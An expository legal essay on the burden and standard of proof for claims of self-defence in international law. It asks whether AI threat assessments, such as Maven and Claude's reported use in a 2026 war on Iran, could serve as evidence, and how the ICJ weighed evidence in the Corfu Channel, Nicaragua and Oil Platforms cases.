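# Evidentiary Standards for AI Threat Assessments in Decisions to Use Force

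## The law of self-defence, the language of proof and AI threat assessments

International law lets a state use force to defend itself against an armed attack. This rule is part of *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force, which is separate from *jus in bello*, the law on how states fight once a war is under way. To decide whether an attack has happened or is about to, a government usually relies on intelligence: intercepted messages, satellite images, informants and, increasingly, software that sifts all of these. No treaty fixes how strong the evidence must be before a state acts in self-defence, or how much of it the state must disclose. Governments and lawyers argued over these questions long before artificial intelligence (AI), most bitterly over Iraq in 2003. Armed forces now use AI models to interpret intelligence, which raises the question of whether a model's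 output could count as evidence.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter's drafters chose the word "force" deliberately. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had regulated "resort to war", which let governments argue that a smaller operation was not a war. Some governments have since made a similar argument from the phrase about territorial integrity, claiming for instance that a humanitarian intervention is not "against" a state's territorial integrity. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by a committee of specialists from about twenty countries, rejects that reading. The Charter's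 drafters added the phrase to reassure weaker states, not to narrow the ban.

States broadly accept two exceptions to the ban on using force. One is authorisation by the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then authorise states to use force, usually with the words "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". The committee insists that a resolution either authorises force or does not, and that nobody may infer authorisation from hints. On this route, the Council collectively considers the case for force before the fighting starts.

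The other exception is self-defence, which allows a state to act first and justify itself afterwards. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. The state must immediately report its action to the Council, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter. Failing to send one does not make a lawful defence unlawful, but it may count as evidence that the state was not acting in self-defence.

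An armed attack is a use of force grave enough to trigger the right, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, measures gravity by the attack's "scale and effects". The committee thinks the bar is fairly low in practice, and that most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage meet it. Customary law also requires necessity, meaning that no peaceful means would stop the attack, and proportionality, meaning that the harm from the response must not outweigh its defensive purpose. Whether a state may strike before the attack has begun is disputed, and those who accept this anticipatory self-defence require that the attack be imminent.

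Almost all of these conditions depend on facts, such as whether the missile came from that country, whether it was aimed or went astray, and whether another month of talks would have worked.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which side must establish a disputed fact, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be before a judge treats that fact as established. James Green's article *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* draws this distinction, which public arguments about war often overlook.

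In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ (2003) placed the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence. The United States had attacked Iranian oil installations in the Gulf in October 1987 and defended this as a response to a missile that had struck the tanker *Sea Isle City*. Iran sued, and the court held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it but had not done so. A party that relies on an exception to a rule must normally establish the facts that make it apply, so the remaining doubt about who fired the missile counted against the United States.

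The Court never told the parties how much proof would have been enough. Higgins (2003) voted for the outcome but, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, criticised her colleagues for failing to identify the standard they were applying. The table below lists the usual candidates from lowest to highest. The examples are invented, and a good advocate could dispute any of them.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Example: did state B fire the missile that hit state A's ship? |
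|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | Support the claim well enough to stand if nobody answers it | Fragments from a type of missile that B owns |
| Preponderance of evidence, or balance of probabilities | Make the claim more likely than not | The fragments, and a radar track that starts near B's coast |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim highly probable, with no serious rival explanation | The fragments, the track and an intercepted order to fire |
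| Beyond reasonable doubt | Establish the claim to near-certainty | All of these, and consistent confessions from the launch crew |

The standard in the third row is the least settled. Some arbitral tribunals have demanded clear and convincing evidence for allegations such as fraud or corruption, and one placed that standard above the balance of probabilities and below the criminal standard. Jus Mundi's *Standard of proof* (2023) records that others applied the balance of probabilities to the same kinds of allegation. International judges also use looser phrases, such as "sufficient" or "fully conclusive" evidence. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that these may be different wordings for the familiar standards, which would make the ICJ's practice more consistent than it appears. Lawyers disagree about which standard governs a claim of self-defence.

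### Who judges a claim of self-defence

In a criminal trial, the court weighs the evidence before anyone punishes the accused. Under *jus ad bellum*, the state that wants to use force judges the evidence first, and any court weighs it afterwards. In practice, a handful of people make that first judgment.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how small the group can be. Two days earlier, President Trump had asked a few advisers for their views in the White House Situation Room. According to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction, the White House counsel told him that the plan was legally permissible. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, was not there. She told a Senate committee on 18 March that it was not the intelligence agencies' responsibility to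 determine what is an imminent threat. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, attended the meeting and briefed the president, so a former chair of the National Intelligence Council went too far in concluding, in an article for USC Dornsife, that the agencies had no part in the decision. But if Gabbard's account of her role is right, the people who knew the evidence best left the legal test to others. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House attributed the decision to past Iranian threats and "the president's feeling, based on fact" that the threat was imminent.

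After a state invokes self-defence, the Security Council and other governments assess its claim. The Council receives the state's Article 51 letter and can demand that the fighting stop, although any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, including one about its own war. Other governments state their views in debates and public statements. When Israel invoked self-defence against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, most of the states that spoke, including eleven of the Council's fifteen members, appeared to accept the claim, but many of them objected to the scale of Israel's response.

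Courts review a use of force late, if at all. The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and a judgment can take as long as it did in Oil Platforms, which was decided sixteen years after the first American attack. The International Law Association committee therefore warns that states may need to present evidence of necessity after the event, to the Security Council or elsewhere. If a case took as long as Oil Platforms, a government that had relied on a model's output would have to explain software it had probably retired years earlier.

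### What an AI threat assessment is

An AI threat assessment is a model's prediction of whether, when or by whom an attack will be made, which people use to decide what to do. The software that produces it is a type of decision-support system, which informs a human decision but does not make it. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, which concerns self-defence, Roscini (2026) classifies these systems by what they produce.

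A descriptive system organises and presents data. The US military's Maven Smart System does this when it draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone video.

A predictive system uses patterns in past data to estimate how probable a future event is. *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, published by the World Peace Foundation, gives a simple example. After the war on Iran had begun, the foundation's Alex de Waal asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write the memo that a national security adviser might have given the president before the attack, using only material published by 26 February 2026. In about four minutes, Claude produced scenarios with probabilities: 40 to 50 percent for a prolonged regional war, 35 to 45 percent for a stalemate that strengthened Iran's hardliners and 10 to 15 percent for a rapid political collapse. It also forecast that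 Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz. De Waal checked the dates of the sources, but he already knew how the war had opened when he wrote the prompt, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of predictive output than as a test of foresight.

A prescriptive system goes on to recommend an action. Maven does this too when it proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out a strike.

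Most threat assessments are predictive. Roscini describes a model that would analyse records of past conflicts, open-source intelligence, social media, diplomatic messages, military capabilities and geopolitical trends, and forecast whether and when a tense situation will turn into an armed attack, and on what scale. A model might also estimate whether an attacker who has stopped will strike again, which Roscini compares to the software some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The comparison is a reason for caution, since there have been far fewer wars than criminal defendants to learn from.

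Officials may treat a description as a prediction, for example by reading a jump in the number of missile launchers that have left their shelters as a forecast. Most machine-learning systems also have some randomness and can give different outputs for the same input, so a government could run the same intelligence through a model twice and get two different estimates of the danger.

Roscini observes that legal scholars have mostly studied military AI under *jus in bello* and have paid little attention to its role in decisions to start using force. Public information about AI in the war on Iran likewise mostly concerns the conduct of the war rather than the decision to start it.

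### Maven and Claude in the 2026 war on Iran

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven puts many streams of data on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label objects in images, analysts check the labels, and an officer can then pick a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike without leaving the program. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38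 days.

Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions and let officers question the data in ordinary language. According to a former chief technology officer of the project, such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. The military kept using Claude in Iran even though, hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it. That order followed a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of military use.

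Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a combined system that generates lists of targets and ranks them by strategic importance. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, likewise says that Maven, with Claude inside it, helped prioritize targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Central Command has confirmed only that it uses a range of AI tools to manage data. In all of these accounts, the AI helped conduct a war that the president had already ordered.

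*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Of these uses, intelligence assessment is the closest to threat assessment, but the term could equally mean an estimate of whether Iran was about to attack or a summary of where its radars were. The report concerns the period of the strikes and does not link these assessments to the decision to begin them.

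No public account shows a model's output informing the decision to go to war. The reconstruction carried by The Irish Times, based on extensive anonymous interviews, mentions no AI system at any stage. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, made his case in the Situation Room, with the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, on a screen behind him. American analysts tested it overnight and judged that killing Iran's leader and crippling its military were achievable, but that the hoped-for uprising and change of regime were detached from reality. In late February, intelligence that the leadership would soon gather above ground brought the timing forward, and Trump gave the order on 27 February.

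A model may still have been involved. Maven already had users on the Joint Staff and in the intelligence agencies, so the analysts who worked through that night may have had such tools, and reporters who interview officials about meetings might not hear about their use. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment even on how Maven had performed in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026). AI may also have mattered indirectly, by making a very large and fast opening attack look feasible. In *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones, a scholar of military lawyers, said that the strikes would have been almost impossible in that form without AI, though he was judging from outside.

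The one prominent allegation that software produced the grounds for a war concerns the earlier Israeli attack on Iran in June 2025. Crooke (2025), in *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War*, an opinion piece, traced the claim that Iran was close to a bomb to a Palantir algorithm at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, rejected this at a UN press conference that October. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of the event, he said that AI tools help the agency filter and order information, while inspectors draw the conclusions. Software may still have influenced which information the inspectors looked at, but Crooke's piece is weak evidence for anything stronger.

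## What a state has to prove before it may use force

A state that claims self-defence has to prove the armed attack, its gravity and who was responsible for it, and then that its own response is necessary and proportionate. On most views of the law, proof that Iran was close to a bomb in June 2025 would not have been enough to justify Israel's attack. Some of what a state must prove concerns past events that leave evidence, but governments argue most about the parts that are predictions.

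### The attack and its author

An attack that has already landed is usually easy to prove because it leaves wreckage, casualties and radar tracks, but mistakes are still possible in the first minutes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine commander decided to fire a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding around his vessel. Another officer refused to authorise the launch because he correctly judged that the explosions did not prove war had broken out. Roscini, who retells the incident, wonders whether an AI system would have been as cautious.

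If an attack is still going on, nobody disputes the victim's right to resist it. If it has stopped, the victim also has to show that force is needed to prevent another. Force for that purpose can be lawful, but force used long after an isolated attack is a reprisal, which international law prohibits. The evidence that another attack is coming might be a pattern of earlier strikes or troops that stay in position after a raid, and an AI model's forecast of a second strike would rest on signs like these.

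The gravity of an attack is also easier to show afterwards, when a state can count the dead and assess the damage. Software that compares images from before and after a strike can speed this up. The United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack, so gravity matters less on its view. Before an attack, a government has to estimate gravity from the weapons and forces it expects the attacker to use. *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (Lubell 2014) suggests requiring greater gravity for an expected attack than for one that has occurred. Writers who would let a state strike first usually have a devastating attack in mind. The danger of nuclear weapons may therefore describe the only kind of case in which a first strike could be justified, rather than give a reason to allow more first strikes.

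Identifying the attacker can be hard even when the attack is beyond doubt. A missile leaves fragments and a flight path, but a sea mine or a cyberattack may leave very little. In Oil Platforms, the ICJ described the mining of an American warship as the work of an "unidentified agency". A model could match a radar track to a launch site, or one computer intrusion to earlier ones, far faster than analysts can, but the real attacker could try to deceive it. Roscini lists false internet addresses, networks of hijacked computers and deepfakes as ways to make a system blame the wrong state. Speed also matters less here because the law lets a victim take some time to establish who attacked it before it responds.

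### Whether force is needed, and how much

To prove that force is necessary, a state has to show that it could reasonably expect negotiation, sanctions, police work or purely defensive measures to fail, though it does not have to try every peaceful option first. While an attack is under way, lawyers nearly always presume that this expectation is reasonable. Before an attack begins, much of the evidence is diplomatic, including what the other side offered, how it answered a demand to stop, and whether the Security Council was already dealing with the danger effectively.

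Roscini thinks that predictive models and simulated war games could give leaders more confidence about whether measures short of force would work. But a model has data only on talks in other crises, not on the talks that a government decided not to hold. Its output could also count against the government that commissioned it. The law judges a state on the information reasonably available to it, and Roscini expects that AI could raise this standard by making more information available. A government would find it hard to argue that force was its only option if its own model had estimated that another month of negotiation had a fair chance of success.

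Proportionality concerns the state's own plans as much as the enemy's. Some lawyers compare the response with the attack it answers, but most compare it with what is needed to stop the attack, so the response may be larger than the attack if nothing smaller would work. The evidence includes the choice of targets and weapons, and the operation's length and geographic reach. When Britain fought to recover the Falkland Islands in 1982, it generally did not attack military targets on the Argentine mainland. In Armed Activities, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda, the ICJ treated the capture of airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border as a point against Uganda.

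Models are probably most useful for assessing proportionality, since they can estimate blast damage, civilian deaths and environmental harm for each option. If a model estimates 400 civilian deaths, somebody still has to decide whether stopping the attack justifies that many, and Roscini doubts that software can weigh such different things against each other. If the state strikes first, the harm it hopes to prevent is also a forecast. Necessity and proportionality apply throughout the fighting, so the state has to keep gathering evidence for both.

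### Capability and intent

Who fired a missile is already a fact, and evidence of it can keep emerging for years, but a state's leaders may not yet have decided whether to attack next month. Governments therefore infer a coming attack from capability (weapons, troops and deployments) and intent (plans, orders and declared aims). Satellites and drones can detect much of a state's capability, and systems such as Maven label the imagery. Intent is harder to observe and can change overnight. Lubell points out that a commander can turn back troops marching towards a border, and that a state may load missiles and never fire them.

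An adversary's capability alone has usually failed to justify using force. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and argued that it would have been too late to act once the reactor was running. The Security Council condemned the attack, and Britain saw no "instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". Iraq might one day have built a bomb, but Israel could not point to a planned Iraqi attack.

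Troops near a border may not be enough to prove that an attack is imminent. An international inquiry into the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia concluded that the Russian forces near the Georgian border may have indicated an abstract danger, but that there was not enough evidence of an imminent Russian attack. Israel's first strike in the 1967 war gained wider acceptance. Some scholars argue that most governments believed Israel's Arab neighbours were about to attack, though others dispute this.

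Hostile speeches are evidence of intent, but Lubell does not think a state can identify an attack it has to stop from general animosity and political rhetoric. By that standard, the past Iranian threats the White House cited in 2026 would have needed support from more specific evidence, such as a plan or an order. A language model could read every speech an enemy leader has given and report a rise in hostility, but this would only give the government more of the same weak evidence.

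### When a state may strike first

Lawyers' disagreements about anticipatory self-defence are partly about what evidence should be enough. Suppose state B has moved missile units towards its border with state A, and B's president has promised to destroy A.

On the strictest view, a state may not use force until an attack on it begins. This follows the wording of Article 51 and avoids the need to judge predictions, because the state can point to an actual launch. Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on self-defence, would allow force slightly earlier, once the attacker commits itself to a course that appears irreversible. Lubell replies that this settles little, because if the missiles are in the air, the attack has begun, and if the attacker can still call it off, the defender is acting on a prediction. The ICJ has twice declined to say whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

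The classic test for using force before an attack comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces boarded it in American territory because they believed it was supplying rebels in Canada, then set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. In a letter of 1841, which he quoted to the British again in 1842, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that they show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". To meet this test, a state would have to show, perhaps with an intercepted launch order, that its adversary was about to fire and that there was no time to try anything else.

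The Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's formula to Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway in 1940 to prevent an Allied landing. It rejected the claim because the invasion might at most have prevented an Allied occupation at some later date. In 2004, a UN panel accepted a right to act against imminent attacks, though many lawyers still deny that the Charter allows it.

The "last window of opportunity" view lets state A strike state B even earlier if this is A's last chance to defend itself effectively, for example because B will soon move its missiles into tunnels that A's bombs cannot reach. The view has some appeal, since a right to self-defence that begins only when defence has become impossible is worth little. But it changes what A has to prove. A may be able to show from its own engineering data that the missiles will be out of reach by March, but that would not be evidence that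 B intends to fire them in April.

Lubell objects that it is unclear which event the window is supposed to precede. It could be B's acquisition of a weapon, its preparations for a particular attack, or the last moment when bombing would work. A more distant danger leaves more chances to prevent it without force.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles in 2012 for self-defence against attacks by armed groups, not states. Under the principles, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the circumstances, including the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity, its likely scale, and whether the state will have later opportunities to act effectively with less collateral harm. A state need not know where the attack will take place or precisely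 what form it will take, if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that the attack is imminent.

A model's output fits Bethlehem's list more easily than Webster's formula, because a model might estimate the probability and scale of an attack and the chance of later opportunities to act. A forecast that a group has a 70 percent chance of bombing some European city within a month would be relevant under his principles, but it would fail Lubell's test, which requires a specific and identifiable attack. Lubell accepts that terrorists are unpredictable, but thinks a state that acts against an unknown attack has abandoned the requirement of imminence. Critics of Bethlehem also complained that his principles reflected the legal opinions of powerful states more than the general practice of states.

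The Israeli attack on Iran in June 2025 has renewed this debate. *The Twelve-Day Iran-Israel War and Reconsidering the Criterion of Immediacy* (2026), a study by lawyers at Islamic Azad University in Iran, finds that assessing self-defence in that war meant interpreting intelligence indicators, cyber activity and patterns of hostile conduct, not just a single overt act. It concludes that AI can strengthen the verifiable evidence of a threat, but that people must make the legal judgment. It also warns that relying too much on AI could encourage states to interpret the right of self-defence too broadly. The study is based on legal sources and a case study, so it does not show how well any AI system performs.

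### Force against attacks that are years away

Some lawyers would welcome a broader right to use force if the forecasts were good enough. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard argued that AI should be able to authorise action against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They discuss "embodied" AI, meaning AI in a robot, and focus mostly on influence operations, such as propaganda that turns a population against its government. They leave open whether a machine should also authorise direct force, but their reasoning about necessity would also cover it.

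Arguments for early force start from a real weakness in the law. Early force normally fails the necessity test because the state still has time to try alternatives, but a state that waits until time has run out may have nothing left to defend. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, for example, a response may be little more than retaliation.

If a machine in 2021 predicts an attack in 2029, force is plainly not a last resort in the circumstances of 2021. Grimal and Pollard would have the machine apply the last-resort test to the circumstances of 2029 instead. They compare it to a chess engine that has worked through every move and countermove. If every sequence ends in a grave attack, the machine has in effect already tried the alternatives, and waiting would only make the harm worse.

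Roscini treats imminence as a sign that no alternative to force remains, not as a separate requirement. On that view, a state with better proof that nothing else would work should not need to show imminence. The ICJ has said something similar outside the law on force. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, it accepted that a distant peril might count as imminent once it was certain and inevitable. Lubell notes that the case concerned an environmental danger that scientists could assess, while a forecast of war is a guess about another government's intentions.

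Grimal and Pollard would also require the machine to verify that the adversary was able to carry out its threat and committed to doing so, and that force was a last resort. The machine could then choose only military targets, and would have to take account of civilian harm and of rebuilding after the war.

Roscini answers that the argument mistakes statistical probability for certainty. Chess has two players and a fixed set of moves, while a crisis between states has no such limits. Grimal and Pollard concede much of this, accepting that it is reasonable to doubt perfect prediction with present technology, and rest their case on future machines. But they also write that AI may never predict "the" future and might instead predict all possible futures, which would not be enough. Those futures would include some with an attack and some without, so a state that acted on them might strike a country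 that was never going to attack. The comparison with chess also overstates what engines do, since they examine only some lines of play and estimate the rest.

Roscini adds that even if an attack were inevitable, the state would still have to show that it had no peaceful means of averting it, and the more time it has, the greater the pressure to find one. Grimal and Pollard could reply that their machine has already considered those means, but moving the test to 2029 does not show that it has. Almost any attack looks unavoidable the night before, so nearly every real attack would pass a test set at that date. The state needs to know whether anything it could do between 2021 and 2029 would prevent the attack, which is again the ordinary necessity test.

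Grimal and Pollard imagine a hostile power, Hegemone, that gathers troops on Ganymede, an island thirty miles from the state of Europa, and says they are there for an exercise. They agree that Europa could not lawfully use force under the present rules. One influence operation they consider would remind Ganymede of its old ties with Europa and of the danger of hosting Hegemone's troops. If that message might still persuade Ganymede to send the troops away, an attack is not inevitable and force is not yet a last resort.

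## How the International Court of Justice has weighed evidence of armed attacks

Only three claims of self-defence have reached a full judgment at the ICJ, in 1986, 2003 and 2005. The Court rejected all three, in each case partly because the evidence was weak. An older judgment, about mines in the Corfu Channel, shows how the Court handles indirect evidence of a hostile act. All four cases concerned past events, so the Court did not have to assess a forecast. They still show what kinds of evidence the judges trusted, which would be relevant if a state offered the Court an AI model's output.

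The Court has few rules about evidence. It considers almost anything the two sides file and decides how much weight to give each item. Most of its evidence comes from the states in the case, although it can also question witnesses, ask for documents and appoint its own experts.

### Corfu Channel: inferring what a state knew

On 22 October 1946 the British destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Corfu and the mainland. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945 without finding a mine, yet three weeks after the explosions its minesweepers cut 22 moored German GY mines there. Britain sued for compensation, alleging that Albania had laid the mines, connived with whoever did, or at least known about them.

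In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ treated each allegation separately. Britain barely argued that Albania had laid the mines itself, since Albania had no navy, and the Court did not pursue the point.

On connivance, Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. Its main witness, Karel Kovacic, a former officer in the Yugoslav navy, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik, and that the ships had left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik. It then held that what Kovacic had seen himself did not prove that those ships had laid mines off Albania, and that what others had told him was only allegation, "falling short of conclusive evidence". Britain also relied on a treaty of friendship between Yugoslavia and Albania, and on its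 belief that no other country nearby had GY mines. The Court found no proof that Yugoslavia had any, and did not think a treaty could show that two allies had committed a crime together. It wrote that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" needed a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

That left the claim that Albania had known about the minefield. The Court refused to presume this just because the mines lay in Albanian waters, and it kept the burden of proof on Britain. But it recognised that when something happens on territory that one state controls, the victim often cannot get direct proof. It therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

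Two groups of facts persuaded the judges. The first concerned Albania's behaviour. It had guarded the channel so closely that its coastal guns fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. When Britain swept the mines that November, Albania protested to the UN about the sweep but never complained that somebody had mined its waters. It also opened no inquiry, although Greece had done so immediately.

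The Court also relied on geography. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookout posts. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts used a small, blacked-out motor ship to test what lookouts could have seen and heard. From one of the posts they heard its engine at 1,800 metres, sighted it at 570 metres and could still see it at about 1,900. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

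In Corfu Channel, the ICJ let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence but still required it to remove any reasonable doubt. A state that fires a missile or launches a cyberattack usually controls the place where the best evidence is, so its victim could cite the case to argue from circumstantial patterns, including ones that a model had found. But Britain had already proved that someone had mined Albanian waters, and it won only by showing that Albania knew about the mines. It never proved who laid them, and the Court wrote that the culprits "remain unknown".

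### Nicaragua: newspapers, officials and an alleged flow of arms

In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and Nicaragua sued. The United States answered that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua, but it withdrew from the case before the Court heard the merits. The judges had to establish facts about secret operations during a war, without the United States taking part. So in its 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the ICJ explained in unusual detail how much it trusted each kind of source.

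The Court did not accept newspaper reports as proof of a fact, even when they seemed objective. They could support other evidence, and consistent coverage could show that something was public knowledge, as in the Tehran hostage case of 1980. But the Court warned that many reports may come from one source, and are then worth no more as evidence than that source. The same caution would apply to an AI model that processes press reports from around the world, since it might count one rumour hundreds of times.

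Statements by ministers and presidents counted most when they acknowledged something unfavourable to their own side, which the Court could treat as a form of admission. Otherwise the Court treated ministers' evidence "with great reserve", because a member of a government at war will probably avoid saying anything that could hurt its case. It had good reason to be careful, since Nicaragua's foreign minister and the American secretary of state had sworn to contradictory accounts.

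The Court also refused to treat a witness's opinion about how probable a fact was as evidence if the witness had no direct knowledge of that fact. Such an opinion might help alongside other material but was "not proof in itself". A model's estimate that an attack is 80 percent likely closely resembles such an opinion, though the Court was discussing human witnesses, whose opinions it called subjective.

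Nicaragua proved much of its own case under these rules. The Court found that the American president had authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports, relying partly on a report in the Senate of what the CIA's director had told its intelligence committee. At a press conference in October 1983, a reporter asked President Reagan about a raid on the oil tanks at Corinto. Reagan would not discuss specific operations but defended covert action in general. The Court took this as an admission that the United States was involved in the raid, though not that its own personnel had taken part. It did not attribute two other raids to the United States because nothing linked American personnel or their hired agents to them. It also held that by pleading self-defence, the United States had accepted responsibility for some but not all of the acts Nicaragua complained of.

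The American defence depended on the weapons reaching El Salvador, and the evidence on this point was mixed. David MacMichael, a former CIA employee who testified for Nicaragua, said that American intelligence had detected no such traffic while he worked at the agency, from March 1981 to April 1983. Under questioning from the bench, he conceded that he believed Nicaragua's government had been involved in the traffic in late 1980 and early 1981.

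The judges found a Nicaraguan record of an August 1981 meeting more useful. In it, an American diplomat mentioned that Nicaragua had halted the flow of arms that March, and nobody on the Nicaraguan side contradicted him. The *New York Times* also reported that the Nicaraguan leader Daniel Ortega had said the authorities stopped the use of an airstrip for this kind of activity around that time. The Court reasoned that Nicaragua could hardly have closed the route so promptly if it had not existed.

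Other American evidence sounded stronger but persuaded the Court less. In 1983 a congressional intelligence committee said it could conclude "with certainty" that the arms passed through Nicaragua with its government's help, but the judges could not see the intelligence behind this conclusion. The State Department had published documents captured from Salvadoran rebels that referred repeatedly to "Lagos", which American officials said was a code name for Nicaragua. Without an expert to explain the code, the Court could not tell whether they were right. A map from a rebel camp showed routes for smuggling arms, but did not show that any of them started in Nicaragua.

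The ICJ found that arms had reached El Salvador's rebels through Nicaragua intermittently until early 1981. It held that the evidence was insufficient to show any significant traffic after that, or to show that Nicaragua's government was responsible for the traffic at any time. The court reasoned in part that if extensive American surveillance had not traced the shipments, they were either small or so easy to hide that Nicaragua's government might not have known about them either. A state that boasts about what its AI systems can detect should expect the same argument, because the better its surveillance, the more a lack of findings counts against its claim.

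In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court held that supplying arms to rebels is not an armed attack, so better evidence of the arms shipments would not have made the American claim of self-defence succeed. The Court referred to "convincing evidence" but did not name a standard of proof for the facts.

### Oil Platforms: the missile and the *Sea Isle City*

During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, both countries mined the Gulf, and neutral shipping suffered heavily. The United States put its flag on some Kuwaiti tankers and escorted them. One of these, the *Sea Isle City*, had just finished an escorted voyage on 16 October 1987 when a missile struck it near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew. Three days later, American warships destroyed one Iranian oil platform and badly damaged another.

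Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship that protected commerce between the two countries. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect a state's essential security interests, and the ICJ (2003) interpreted that exception using the law of self-defence. The United States therefore had to meet the usual conditions for self-defence and show that the platforms were legitimate military targets.

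The United States argued that Iranian forces had fired a Silkworm, a Chinese-made anti-ship missile, from Iraq's Fao peninsula, which Iran had occupied since 1986.

| Evidence that Iran fired the missile | The Court's response |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images of four alleged missile sites in the Fao area, with an expert's report | Not clear enough to show Iranian launch equipment, even with help from both sides' experts |
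| Fragments of missiles from similar incidents earlier in 1987 | "Suggestive, but no more", since nobody had recovered a piece of this missile |
| A Kuwaiti officer's statement that he had watched the missile fly over | Unreliable: he spoke ten years later, saw neither the launch nor the impact, and signed an Arabic version that did not give the missile's bearing |
| A warning by Iran's president, three months earlier, that Iran would attack if the United States did not leave the region | Plainly not enough to make Iran the author of any later attack |
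| *Lloyd's*, *Jane's* and other public sources that blamed Iran | Secondary evidence, with no sign of what it was based on |

Iran denied having any working missile site in the area and suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. It said that Iraq had modified, longer-range Silkworms and that the missile could have followed a curved path, so the direction in which witnesses saw it flying proved little. The United States replied that Silkworms could not follow such a path, that its images showed no Iraqi launch site near Fao, and that its radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf at the time.

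The Court said it did not have to decide, "on the basis of a balance of evidence", whether Iran or Iraq had fired. If the evidence against Iran was insufficient, the American claim failed. This could mean that the United States had to do more than show that Iran was the more likely of the two suspects, or only that the Court would not blame Iraq by default. On the first reading, a model that gave a 65 percent probability that Iran had fired and 35 percent that Iraq had would not have helped the United States much.

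The United States could have argued from Corfu Channel that it could hardly be expected to inspect the alleged launch area, because Iran controlled it. The Court did not relax its approach to inference on that ground, perhaps because the parties disputed whether the missile came from Iranian-held land at all. In Corfu Channel, decided in 1949, nobody doubted by the end of the case that the ships had hit mines in Albanian waters.

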